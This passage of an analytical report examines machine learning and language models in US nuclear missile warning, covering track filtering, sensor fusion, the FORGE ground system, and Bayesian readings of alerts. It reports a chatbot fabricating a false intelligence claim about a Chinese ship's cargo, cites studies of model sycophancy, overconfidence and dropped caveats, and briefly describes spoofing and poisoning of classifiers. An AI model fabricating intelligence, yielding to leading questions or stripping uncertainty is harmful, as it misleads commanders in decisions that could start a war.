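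A Kalman filter's accuracy depends on its model of how the object moves. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity governs almost all of its motion, so a learned model would improve little on a conventional one. Motion is harder to predict while the engines burn, because the thrust is unknown, and for hypersonic glide vehicles, which can turn in the atmosphere. Conventional trackers run several filters at once, each with a different assumption about the motion, and give the most weight to whichever fits best. A model trained on example flights might follow a manoeuvre sooner. But the accuracy of its uncertainty estimate would depend on how closely those examples resembled the real flight, and a badly wrong estimate would put the gate (the region where the tracker looks for the next detection) in the wrong place or make it the wrong size.

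### Merging satellite and radar tracks

A single infrared satellite measures an object's direction well but not its distance, which radar measures precisely. For an ICBM, radar may not detect the object until minutes after the satellite has lost it. Software has to extend the satellite track across that gap, and an error of 10 metres a second in the estimated speed produces a position error of about 3 km after five minutes. The software then compares the extended track with the radar tracks, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and joins those that plausibly belong to the same object.

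Merging tracks can also make the result look more certain than it is. If two tracks each have a variance of 4 and their errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the variance to 2. If both errors come from the same cause, such as a shared clock, the variance stays at 4, but a program that assumes independence still calculates 2. Engineers can correct for shared errors that they know about.

A learned system can take in rawer data from every sensor at once and combine signals too weak for any one sensor to report. This might let it detect a dim missile earlier. But officers may no longer be able to tell what the radar alone would have shown, which weakens the independence between sensors that dual phenomenology depends on.

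The Space Force plans to combine satellite data with radar data, including data from the early-warning radars, in its new ground system, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes a FORGE manager on matching a detection from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US family of warning satellites, to data from a ground radar.

### Classifying the object

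Much of track classification relies on physics. A rocket that puts a satellite into low orbit has to reach nearly 8 km a second, while an ICBM stays below that speed and falls back to Earth. Early in the flight the two can look alike, so conventional software also compares the length of the burn, the acceleration and the changing brightness of the plume with a library of known missiles. These comparisons are easy to explain to an officer, but they work less well when the evidence consists of many weak clues, which a learned classifier can weigh together.

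Telling a warhead from a decoy is hard because, above the atmosphere, gravity moves a light balloon and a heavy warhead along the same path. Software has to use details such as how the object spins. Engineers built a radar in Alaska to separate lethal from non-lethal objects, and Combat Forces Command has accepted it for missile warning. The command credits the radar with proven missile-defence algorithms rather than machine learning. Missile defence needs to separate warheads from decoys more than warning does, because an interceptor must hit the warhead. A warning system that mistakes decoys for warheads can still correctly report an attack, though it may misjudge the attack's size.

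Learned radar classifiers have scored highly in published tests, but on easier problems than those in nuclear early warning. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (2016), Sizhe Chen, Haipeng Wang and colleagues used MSTAR, a US military collection of radar images of ground vehicles. Their network, trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal, identified about 99 per cent of vehicles of ten types in images taken from 15 degrees. When they tested four types from 30 degrees, accuracy fell to about 96 per cent, so the unfamiliar viewing angle raised the error rate several times over.

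Most real data on warheads and decoys are secret. In *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets* (2017), Adriano Persico, Carmine Clemente and colleagues tested their classifier on simulated echoes and on scale replicas in a laboratory. Such tests show that an object's spin carries useful information, but they cannot establish an error rate for real missiles thousands of kilometres away.

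### Projects and their connection to nuclear warning

Announcements about AI and missiles often mix warning with missile defence, which uses some of the same sensors for a different purpose. A false track may waste an interceptor in missile defence, but in nuclear warning it could reach a president. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a February 2026 call for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* describes a programme that would combine AI with tracking satellites and interceptors. Both are missile-defence projects, and the table separates them from projects closer to nuclear warning.

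| Project | Purpose | Stage | Connection to nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Track Reduction | Sort real from false satellite tracks | Due in service by March 2025; no public confirmation | Designed for satellites that nuclear warning relies on |
| FORGE data processing | Detect and track missiles in satellite data | In use at one squadron since September 2025 | Planned support for national warning by early 2027 |
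| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Merge sensor data with intelligence | Call for proposals closed in September 2026 | None shown |
| Decoy-detecting sensors | Guide missile defences | Call for proposals issued in February 2026 | None shown |
| Space-based interceptors | Destroy missiles in flight | Demonstration due in 2028 | None shown |

### Northrop Grumman's false-track filter

The best-documented of these is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the idea won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget in an internal Space Force competition. Staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, and expected the numbers to rise. The software examines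 dozens of features of each track, including speed and altitude, and uses patterns from past operations to classify the track as real or false.

In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real ones. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the same figure for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives 70 per cent. At 1,200 false alarms per real event, an 80 per cent cut would leave 240 and a 70 per cent cut would leave 360. Either cut would save operators a great deal of work, but nearly all the remaining tracks would still be false.

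The published counts are hard to reconcile. A ratio of 1,200 to one implies about five real events among the 6,500 each month, but Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles as normal for a single quiet shift. The figures probably come from different stages of processing. The trial is also weaker evidence about missed missiles than about false alarms. If real events were as rare in the trial as the ratio implies, its 100,000 tracks would have included only about 83 of them, and a filter that caught all 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The engineers may have included many more real events, but the Space Force did not publish the number.

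Accounts also differ about what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events that operators are shown. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. This difference matters more than the one between 70 and 80 per cent, because an officer can correct a wrong label on a visible track but would not see a real missile that the software had removed.

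No public announcement appears to have confirmed that the filter entered service. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still cited it as a 2024 development that could help operators "if successful". The Space Force may have accepted the filter without announcing it, or moved the work to FORGE, which is replacing the older ground software.

### FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system

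FORGE is further along, although DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the Space Force divided it into four programmes after its complexity caused development problems. Space Operations Command accepted the new data-processing software on 23 September 2025 for use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. An officer there told Space Systems Command, the service's purchasing arm, that the software improved messages for missile warning, missile defence and intelligence.

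The contractor, SciTec (2025), describes the software as having "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says it can detect fainter threats sooner and track them longer. SciTec gives no error rates and doesn't say which steps use machine learning. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Software that picks out fainter signals could do the same unless its classifier also improves.

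The squadron's work with FORGE mainly supports regional commanders, so its acceptance of the software does not show that machine learning already feeds the assessment of an attack on North America. It may soon do so, however, because FORGE processes SBIRS data and Sodders reports a plan for it to support, by early 2027, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which performs the round-the-clock national warning mission. *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, October 2026) reported that SciTec had added infrared data from geosynchronous satellites under a $259 million contract.

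Firefly Aerospace (2026), SciTec's parent company, announced that SciTec will also modernise ground-based radars to a common design under a $93.7 million contract. Officers who use satellites and radars to check each other will need to know whether the two share any code or training data, though the contract does not mean that they will.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's call

The Defense Innovation Unit wants its Synthesis Engine to draw on a wider range of material than FORGE, combining live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. It should produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within two.

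In missile defence, three seconds could determine whether an interceptor is launched in time. They matter less in nuclear warning, where warning teams have about three minutes to assess the first data, according to Blair's timeline. A system that exposed a sensor fault would help those teams more than a faster one that did not.

DIU also asks for transparent reasoning, data provenance (a record of where each piece of evidence came from) and a confidence score (the software's estimate of how likely its conclusion is to be right). In an alarm like that of November 1979, provenance could help officers trace a merged warning back to the separate feeds. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that conclusions scored at 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. The call does not require vendors to demonstrate calibration, though it favours those that can test their models on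 representative cases.

The alerts must suit workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no person involved. DIU also asks for direct connections to other machines so the results can drive automated command systems. The call doesn't specify which arrangement would apply to which task.

The call also does not mention nuclear warning. Agahi discusses it as an example of AI that could support nuclear decisions, but Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents it as a tool for missile defence. Peck's reading fits the document better. The same methods could later serve nuclear warning, but a call for prototypes does not show that the Pentagon has decided to use them there.

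### Detecting faulty sensors

Machine learning could also monitor the sensors for faults, as Agahi recommends. The Kalman filter already provides a simple check. If one radar keeps reporting every object 3 km ahead of its predicted position, a radar fault is a more likely explanation than the objects' motion. A machine-learning model could compare temperature, background noise, timing and the number of detections with the sensor's normal pattern, and find a fault that affects each of them only slightly.

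Monitoring sensors for faults may be one of the safest uses of machine learning in warning, provided that the monitor flags suspect data without suppressing it. It also has far more examples to learn from, since sensors run every day. Its main weakness is that a real attack would also look abnormal. A monitor that had learned to associate a sudden rise in detections with broken equipment might cast doubt on a genuine warning. Checking sensors also cannot catch a fault later in the warning system, like that of June 1980.

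### Why learned classifiers can fail

Developers have data from many real missile launches, in tests and in wars, but none from a large nuclear attack. They can therefore check a classifier's ability to recognise a single launch much better than its ability to recognise an attack. Test launches also come disproportionately from known ranges, often one missile at a time, and a model could learn to rely on those circumstances to identify a missile. A salvo from operational silos would then differ from the launches the model had learned to recognise, even if every missile in it were of a known type.

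Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (2021) explains that developers can simulate the plumes of newer missiles from the physics of rocket combustion. They have less to work from when simulating a failure of the warning system itself, because such failures are rare and varied. A model may also learn quirks of the simulator that are absent from real data. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), by Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues, tested this problem by training classifiers only on simulated radar images of vehicles and testing them on real ones. The classifiers reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, but only after the researchers adapted the training to narrow the gap between simulated and real images. The researchers could measure that gap because they had real images to test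 against, but no such data exist for a mass nuclear attack.

New weapons cause a related problem, because a simple classifier trained to choose between a missile, a space launch and debris has to divide its confidence among those three even if the object is something else. Designers can add an "unknown" category, but then they have to decide how strange an object must be to belong there. Stengel said that Northrop would add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared. But someone has to observe a weapon first, and a country might hide its most unusual one until a war. Hruby and Miller point out that conventional rule-based software also breaks down in conditions that nobody wrote a rule for, and that machine learning usually covers more conditions if it has enough data.

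An enemy can also try to deceive the software. Hruby and Miller distinguish spoofing, which gives a working model an input designed to mislead it, from poisoning, which corrupts the model's training data. Researchers often demonstrate spoofing by changing an image in ways too slight for a person to notice. An enemy without access to the satellite's data could not edit its pixels so precisely, but could alter a missile's plume, release decoys or fly the missile on a misleading path. Poisoning may not require such access either. Much of what the United States knows about foreign missiles comes from watching their tests, so the country that conducts those tests controls part of the training data. There is no public evidence that any state has tried either method against a warning system.

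An attacker would want a classifier to mistake its missiles for something harmless, while a third party hoping to start a war might want it to mistake harmless objects for missiles. Making the classifier more likely to label objects as missiles reduces the first danger but increases the second. Hruby and Miller recommend rigorous testing against both spoofing and poisoning before deployment and continuous checks afterwards, but they wrote in 2021 that methods for testing AI systems were at a very early stage.

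Changes to a country's own sensors can also make a model less reliable. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had provided infrared warning since the 1970s (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). FORGE had been processing their data. New satellites will have different sensors and orbits, and GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes a low-orbit network that its developers plan to deliver in phases, with frequent changes of technology. A missile may look different to a new sensor than it did in archived data, and a model trained on that data may misjudge it without any drop in its confidence score.

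Software updates raise the same difficulty. A FORGE official told DefenseScoop to expect new versions once or twice a year, and DIU wants models that their developers can monitor and retrain during use. Frequent retraining helps a classifier keep up with new missiles, but officers may then be relying on a version with different weaknesses from the one that passed the original tests. Engineers can usually work out which alerts will be affected by changing a threshold in conventional software, but after retraining a neural network they have to rerun the old test cases to find out.

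## Language models in describing an attack and reporting it

Once software has sorted the tracks, officers have a list of objects in flight. To characterize an attack, they must turn that list into a description a president can act on: who fired, how many weapons are coming, what they are aimed at, when they will arrive, and perhaps why the attacker fired. Officers get some of these details from sensors. The rest depend on what they know about the attacker, much of which is in written reports. Language models process text, so they are better suited to this work than to processing plumes and radar echoes.

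### What sensors can and cannot answer

| Question | What sensors and physics supply | What officers have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| When will the weapons land? | An impact time for each track | Little, unless a weapon can manoeuvre |
| How many are there? | A count of missiles detected so far | Warheads on each missile; whether more will follow |
| What are they? | Burn time, plume brightness, speed | Whether the warheads are nuclear |
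| What are they aimed at? | A predicted impact area | Which site inside the area is the target |
| Who fired? | A launch point | Whose submarine it was; whether a government gave the order |
| Why? | Nothing directly | Test, accident, limited strike or full attack |

Even the warhead count involves some interpretation. Suppose satellites detect the plumes of 20 missiles that can each carry one to ten warheads. The attack could involve anywhere from 20 to 200 warheads. Officers can't narrow that range from the plumes, so they have to rely on intelligence about how the attacker loads its missiles. Radar may later count the separate objects, but some of them may be decoys.

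Officers also have to partly infer an attacker's targets. F. E. Warren Air Force Base, which runs one of the US missile fields, is next to the city of Cheyenne, Wyoming. If the predicted impact area covers both, officers cannot tell from the tracks whether the attacker aimed at the base or the city, and a president might respond very differently to the two. For a missile launched at sea, the sensors show its position but not which country fired it, so officers have to compare that position with reports of where each country's submarines were.

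Sensors do not measure intent, so radar and satellites could not have established on their own that the Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 were for troop training. A language model that helped officers find and weigh background information about intent would therefore influence the least certain parts of the description.

STRATCOM does some of this work itself. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written for his 2025 confirmation as STRATCOM commander, Correll listed missile threat assessment among the command's six assigned responsibilities. He also said STRATCOM and US Space Command were working together on warning and attack-assessment requirements for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield.

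### Four tasks for a language model

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned in training. This procedure does not check statements against the world, so the model can produce a fabrication, a fluent statement that its sources do not support. Developers reduce this risk by connecting the model to a search system. The system splits documents into passages and converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer.

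Searching for context is the most promising of the tasks. An officer would enter the place and time of a launch and ask whether anything on file explains it, and the software would return a few passages with a short summary. In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, such a tool might have found Norway's undelivered launch notice in seconds, if the radar crews' system had had access to the files that held it.

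Some search mistakes are easier to notice than others. If the software retrieves last year's notice for the same launch site, an officer can open the document and see the date. But if it misses this year's notice, it reports that no notice was found, which is also the correct answer when no notice exists.

A model could also reconcile conflicting reports. For example, a satellite might detect three launches while a radar tracks only two objects, and an intercepted message from the day before might mention an exercise. A useful output would set out where the three sources agree and differ. It would be harmful for the model to explain the discrepancy by adding that the third missile had failed after launch, which is plausible but not reported by any of the sources.

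This danger is serious because such disagreements revealed that several past alarms were false. A model asked to write one coherent account of the mismatched screens at SAC and the Pentagon in June 1980 might have described a first wave of submarine missiles followed by a larger attack from land.

A language model could draft the summary for a commander from the track list, the warning teams' confidence and any relevant intelligence. It might get a number or unit wrong, or leave out a "possibly". Ordinary software can copy counts and impact times from a database into a fixed template without changing them. A language model adds most to the parts that don't fit a template, such as the attacker's likely purpose, which are also the hardest for an officer to check against a sensor.

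Finally, a model could answer questions during a conference call, such as whether this unit has fired from this site before, within seconds from the current data and the archive. The reply could be out of date by the time anyone heard it, because the tracks keep changing. The model could also follow an assumption in the question, as when a commander asks, "These are Russian, aren't they?" In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues applied the same kind of pressure by challenging three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 15 per cent of cases, the challenge led the model to a wrong answer.

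Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in war games, but those experiments test whether the models choose to use force, not the accuracy of a warning.

### What is in use and what is only planned

Intelligence agencies already use language models for some of these tasks. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the US agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. Military use has since spread much further. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo that promises to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models "at all classification levels".

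None of this establishes that a language model helps to characterize missile attacks. STRATCOM's commanders have spoken about AI in much more general terms. In 2024 Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Correll, at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, described the Pentagon as modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. He was listing parallel efforts across the department, not announcing that AI will write attack assessments. Russian and Chinese commanders appear to have said nothing comparable in public about language models in warning.

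The most specific published plan is DIU's Synthesis Engine, which must assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns" and look for signs of what a threat will do next. These requirements cover who fired and, to some extent, why. DIU lists several suitable techniques, including knowledge graphs (databases of how people, places and things are connected), so a supplier could meet the requirements without a language model. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers expect AI to have a key role in commanding the missile shield. Both uses of AI are closer to missile defence than to nuclear warning.

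Former officials go further, but they are speculating. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, suggested that an advanced model inside NC3 might combine intelligence and information about forces faster than people, and perhaps more accurately. He argued that saving a few minutes could matter to a president, but he also expected AI to introduce new kinds of failure. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, said that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and that the limit should be set at the decision to use nuclear weapons.

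Machine-written text could reach STRATCOM even if the command never installed a language model. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* notes that the command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to inform its leaders. An analyst outside the command could use a chatbot to write part of a report, and STRATCOM's staff could read that report during a crisis as ordinary background. This could happen sooner than the adoption of a purpose-built warning assistant, because it requires no new programme, contract or announcement.

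### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

For example, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced this false claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

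Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the error happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

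The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead.

Public accounts do not explain what prompted that second look. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this is probably a misreading. According to the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials found the problem in a report the analyst had written.

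All the sources for the story are anonymous. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described the boarding party, and one of those two, along with another source, described the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", and the claim about war is that person's view of what a boarding would have led to. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations headquarters did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either.

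CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model invented the identification, misread the manifest or relied on a bad source. Prevention depends on the cause, since better search might correct a misreading but not a false document in the database. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so requiring official software might not have helped.

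This case shows that text from a chatbot can enter an official report and lead to military preparations before anyone identifies its origin. It differs from missile warning because no sensor had reported a launch, and a ship moves slowly enough for officials to recheck a report before they act on it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally take that format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but here software had supplied both the format and the conclusion.

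Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating for *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. That may be right, but nobody has published what the analyst thought of the chatbot's answer or what, if anything, the analyst did to check it.

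CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

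### How often models fabricate and overstate

Tests published in 2025 measured some of the relevant weaknesses in civilian settings. In *AA-Omniscience*, the testing company Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one, while declining to answer left its score unchanged. On a scale from −100 to 100, a model that was right as often as wrong would score zero. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

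Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute part of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so guessing always scores better. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and declining to answer would score better.

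OpenAI published an example alongside the paper that compares two of its models on short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The older model gave slightly more right answers, but it would be far worse for a warning officer because three-quarters of its answers would be false.

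Language models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to which of their answers to trust. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues asked models very hard academic questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's o1 answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and its calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was above 80 percentage points. The researchers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would in everyday use, but assessing an unprecedented attack in its first minutes would also be unusually hard.

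The closest test of whether language models drop caveats used scientific texts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence, as when "the treatment helped patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients". Three of the models overstated conclusions in this way in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even though some prompts explicitly asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of overstatement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

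Language models can also omit or change the source of a claim. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent.

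The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. No public test appears to have used missile-warning data either, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of the error rate of a system the Pentagon might install today. Even low error rates can add up across a long summary. If a summary contains 20 claims, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, it has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

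### How a caveat disappears on the way up

A caveat can vanish without anyone inserting a false statement. The invented example below follows one detection through four levels of reporting.

| Level | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor site | One satellite detected three plumes near a test range. The heading fits either the Pacific test area or the western United States. | Nothing |
| Warning centre | Three launches from near a test range, possibly towards the western United States. | The single satellite; the Pacific alternative |
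| Command summary | Three missiles, possibly heading for the western United States. | The test range |
| Spoken briefing | Three missiles heading for the western United States. | "Possibly" |

Each writer only shortened the previous version. The individual changes look minor, but together they removed the facts that point to a test, so the person at the end of the chain does not have them. If each writer had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a given caveat, it would survive three rewrites about 73 per cent of the time.

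Time pressure encourages briefers to cut statements about uncertainty. Blair allots one minute to the president's first briefing, which is enough for roughly 150 words at a normal speaking pace, so every sentence about uncertainty leaves less time to describe the threat or the options.

People left caveats out of reports well before software could help write them. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and then a public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge", along with some of the agencies' dissents, so that uncertain assessments read as facts.

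Even when a word is passed on unchanged, people may take it to mean different things. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. US intelligence agencies now attach numbers to such terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and they state separately how much confidence they have in the underlying evidence.

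Missile-warning teams use "medium confidence" differently from intelligence analysts, as one of three formal answers to whether North America is under threat. A language model that combined a warning message with an intelligence report could easily treat the two uses as equivalent. An analyst's medium confidence in a source might then appear in a summary as medium confidence in an attack, which on Blair's schedule is enough to bring the president onto the call.

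Language models could make caveats more likely to be lost because they make summarising almost effortless. An organisation that once condensed a report twice might do so five times, with a version for each audience. The models also write in an even tone, so one asked to tidy a human draft may remove the signs of doubt that such drafts often contain, such as an awkward qualification or a gap where the writer had nothing to say.

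On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system. The Decoder reports that the military, while using AI to pick thousands of targets, missed a note identifying one as a school. Maven combines several kinds of software, so a language model may not have been involved. But the failure resembles a lost caveat because the system contained the correcting information and the people approving the strike did not act on it.

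Designers can protect some caveats by recording them in fixed fields instead of prose. These fields could list the number of independent sensors, the main alternative explanation and any text a machine wrote, and software could copy them unchanged from one level to the next. Software could also link each sentence of a summary to the passage that supports it. But these fields only preserve doubts that someone has recorded. The people preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently had no indication that a chatbot had identified its cargo until officials went back and checked the report.

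## How error rates and shared data decide what an alert means

A missile alert from two sensors can mean an almost certain attack or a probable false alarm, depending on how rare attacks are, how often harmless events trigger each sensor, and how often the same error affects both. Bayes' rule from probability theory combines these three quantities.

### What one alert means

Call an attack A and an alert E. The chance that both occur is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that an attack triggers an alert. It is also the chance of an alert multiplied by the chance that an alert comes from an attack. The two products must be equal, and dividing both by the chance of an alert gives Bayes' rule:

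P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ P(E)

The bar means "given". P(A) is the prior, the probability of an attack before anyone sees the alert. P(E) is the probability of any alert, true or false, so it equals P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A). In words, the probability that an alert is real is the share of all alerts that attacks cause.

An invented example shows how small that share can be. Suppose a warning system meets 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and one real attack occurs in 1,000 years. The prior is then one in a million per event. A classifier catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Over 1,000 years it will almost certainly flag the one attack, along with about 1,000 harmless events, so any one alert has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real:

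0.999 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The attack rate is a guess, but the number of events is plausible. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), the naval thesis that supplied Hayes's counts, lists 43 to 255 NORAD conferences a year on possible threats from 1977 to 1983, and 1,009 to 3,815 routine ones.

The reliability of a system's alerts depends on how rare real targets are, as well as on the system's accuracy. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, infer from an Indian targeting system's claimed accuracy of 94 per cent that one strike in 17 may be wrong. But that figure covers everything the system classifies, and the military strikes only what the system selects. If one object in 100 were a real target, and the system classified 94 per cent of each kind correctly, it would select 94 real targets and 594 harmless objects out of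 every 10,000, so about six in seven of its selections would be wrong.

### What a second sensor adds

Evidence is easier to combine using odds, because each independent piece multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence in an attack divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. For this classifier it is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. The first alert raises the odds from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and an alert from an independent second sensor of the same quality makes them roughly even.

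If some shared cause makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, its alert is only about ten times more likely in an attack than when the first alert is false. It therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10 instead of 999.

| Evidence | Calm: prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | Crisis: prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alert | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alerts, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
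| Two alerts, one in ten false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

In the calm case, an independent second sensor would repeat about one of the first sensor's 1,000 false alarms, leaving one real double alert and one false. A second sensor with the shared cause would repeat 100. Even if it repeated only ten, a double alert would have a 9 per cent chance of being real. Both versions of the second sensor catch 99.9 per cent of attacks and flag 0.1 per cent of harmless events overall, so engineers who tested it on its own could not tell which version they had.

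### Political tension as evidence

At 1,000 events a year, the crisis prior is about an 8 per cent chance of attack in a month, which is high but not absurd. Hellman recalls in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Moving from calm to crisis raises the probability of an attack after one alert from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the same increase that an independent second sensor would have produced. A crisis also makes the shared fault harder to notice, because officers could still take a probability of 91 per cent as confirmation. But if they believed the sensors were independent, they would think they had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, when the true chance was about one in 11.

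NORAD once formally considered politics when assessing whether an attack was under way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote an account by Blair in which NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites and ground radars. Any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack, so political tension and a false alarm from one sensor system might have been enough. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

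Bayes' rule supports taking tension into account when judging an alert, but knowing that there is a crisis is a poor substitute for radar data. A crisis can last for weeks and raises the prior probability of an attack for every ambiguous event in that time, whereas a radar track is evidence about one particular object.

### How two sensors can share one mistake

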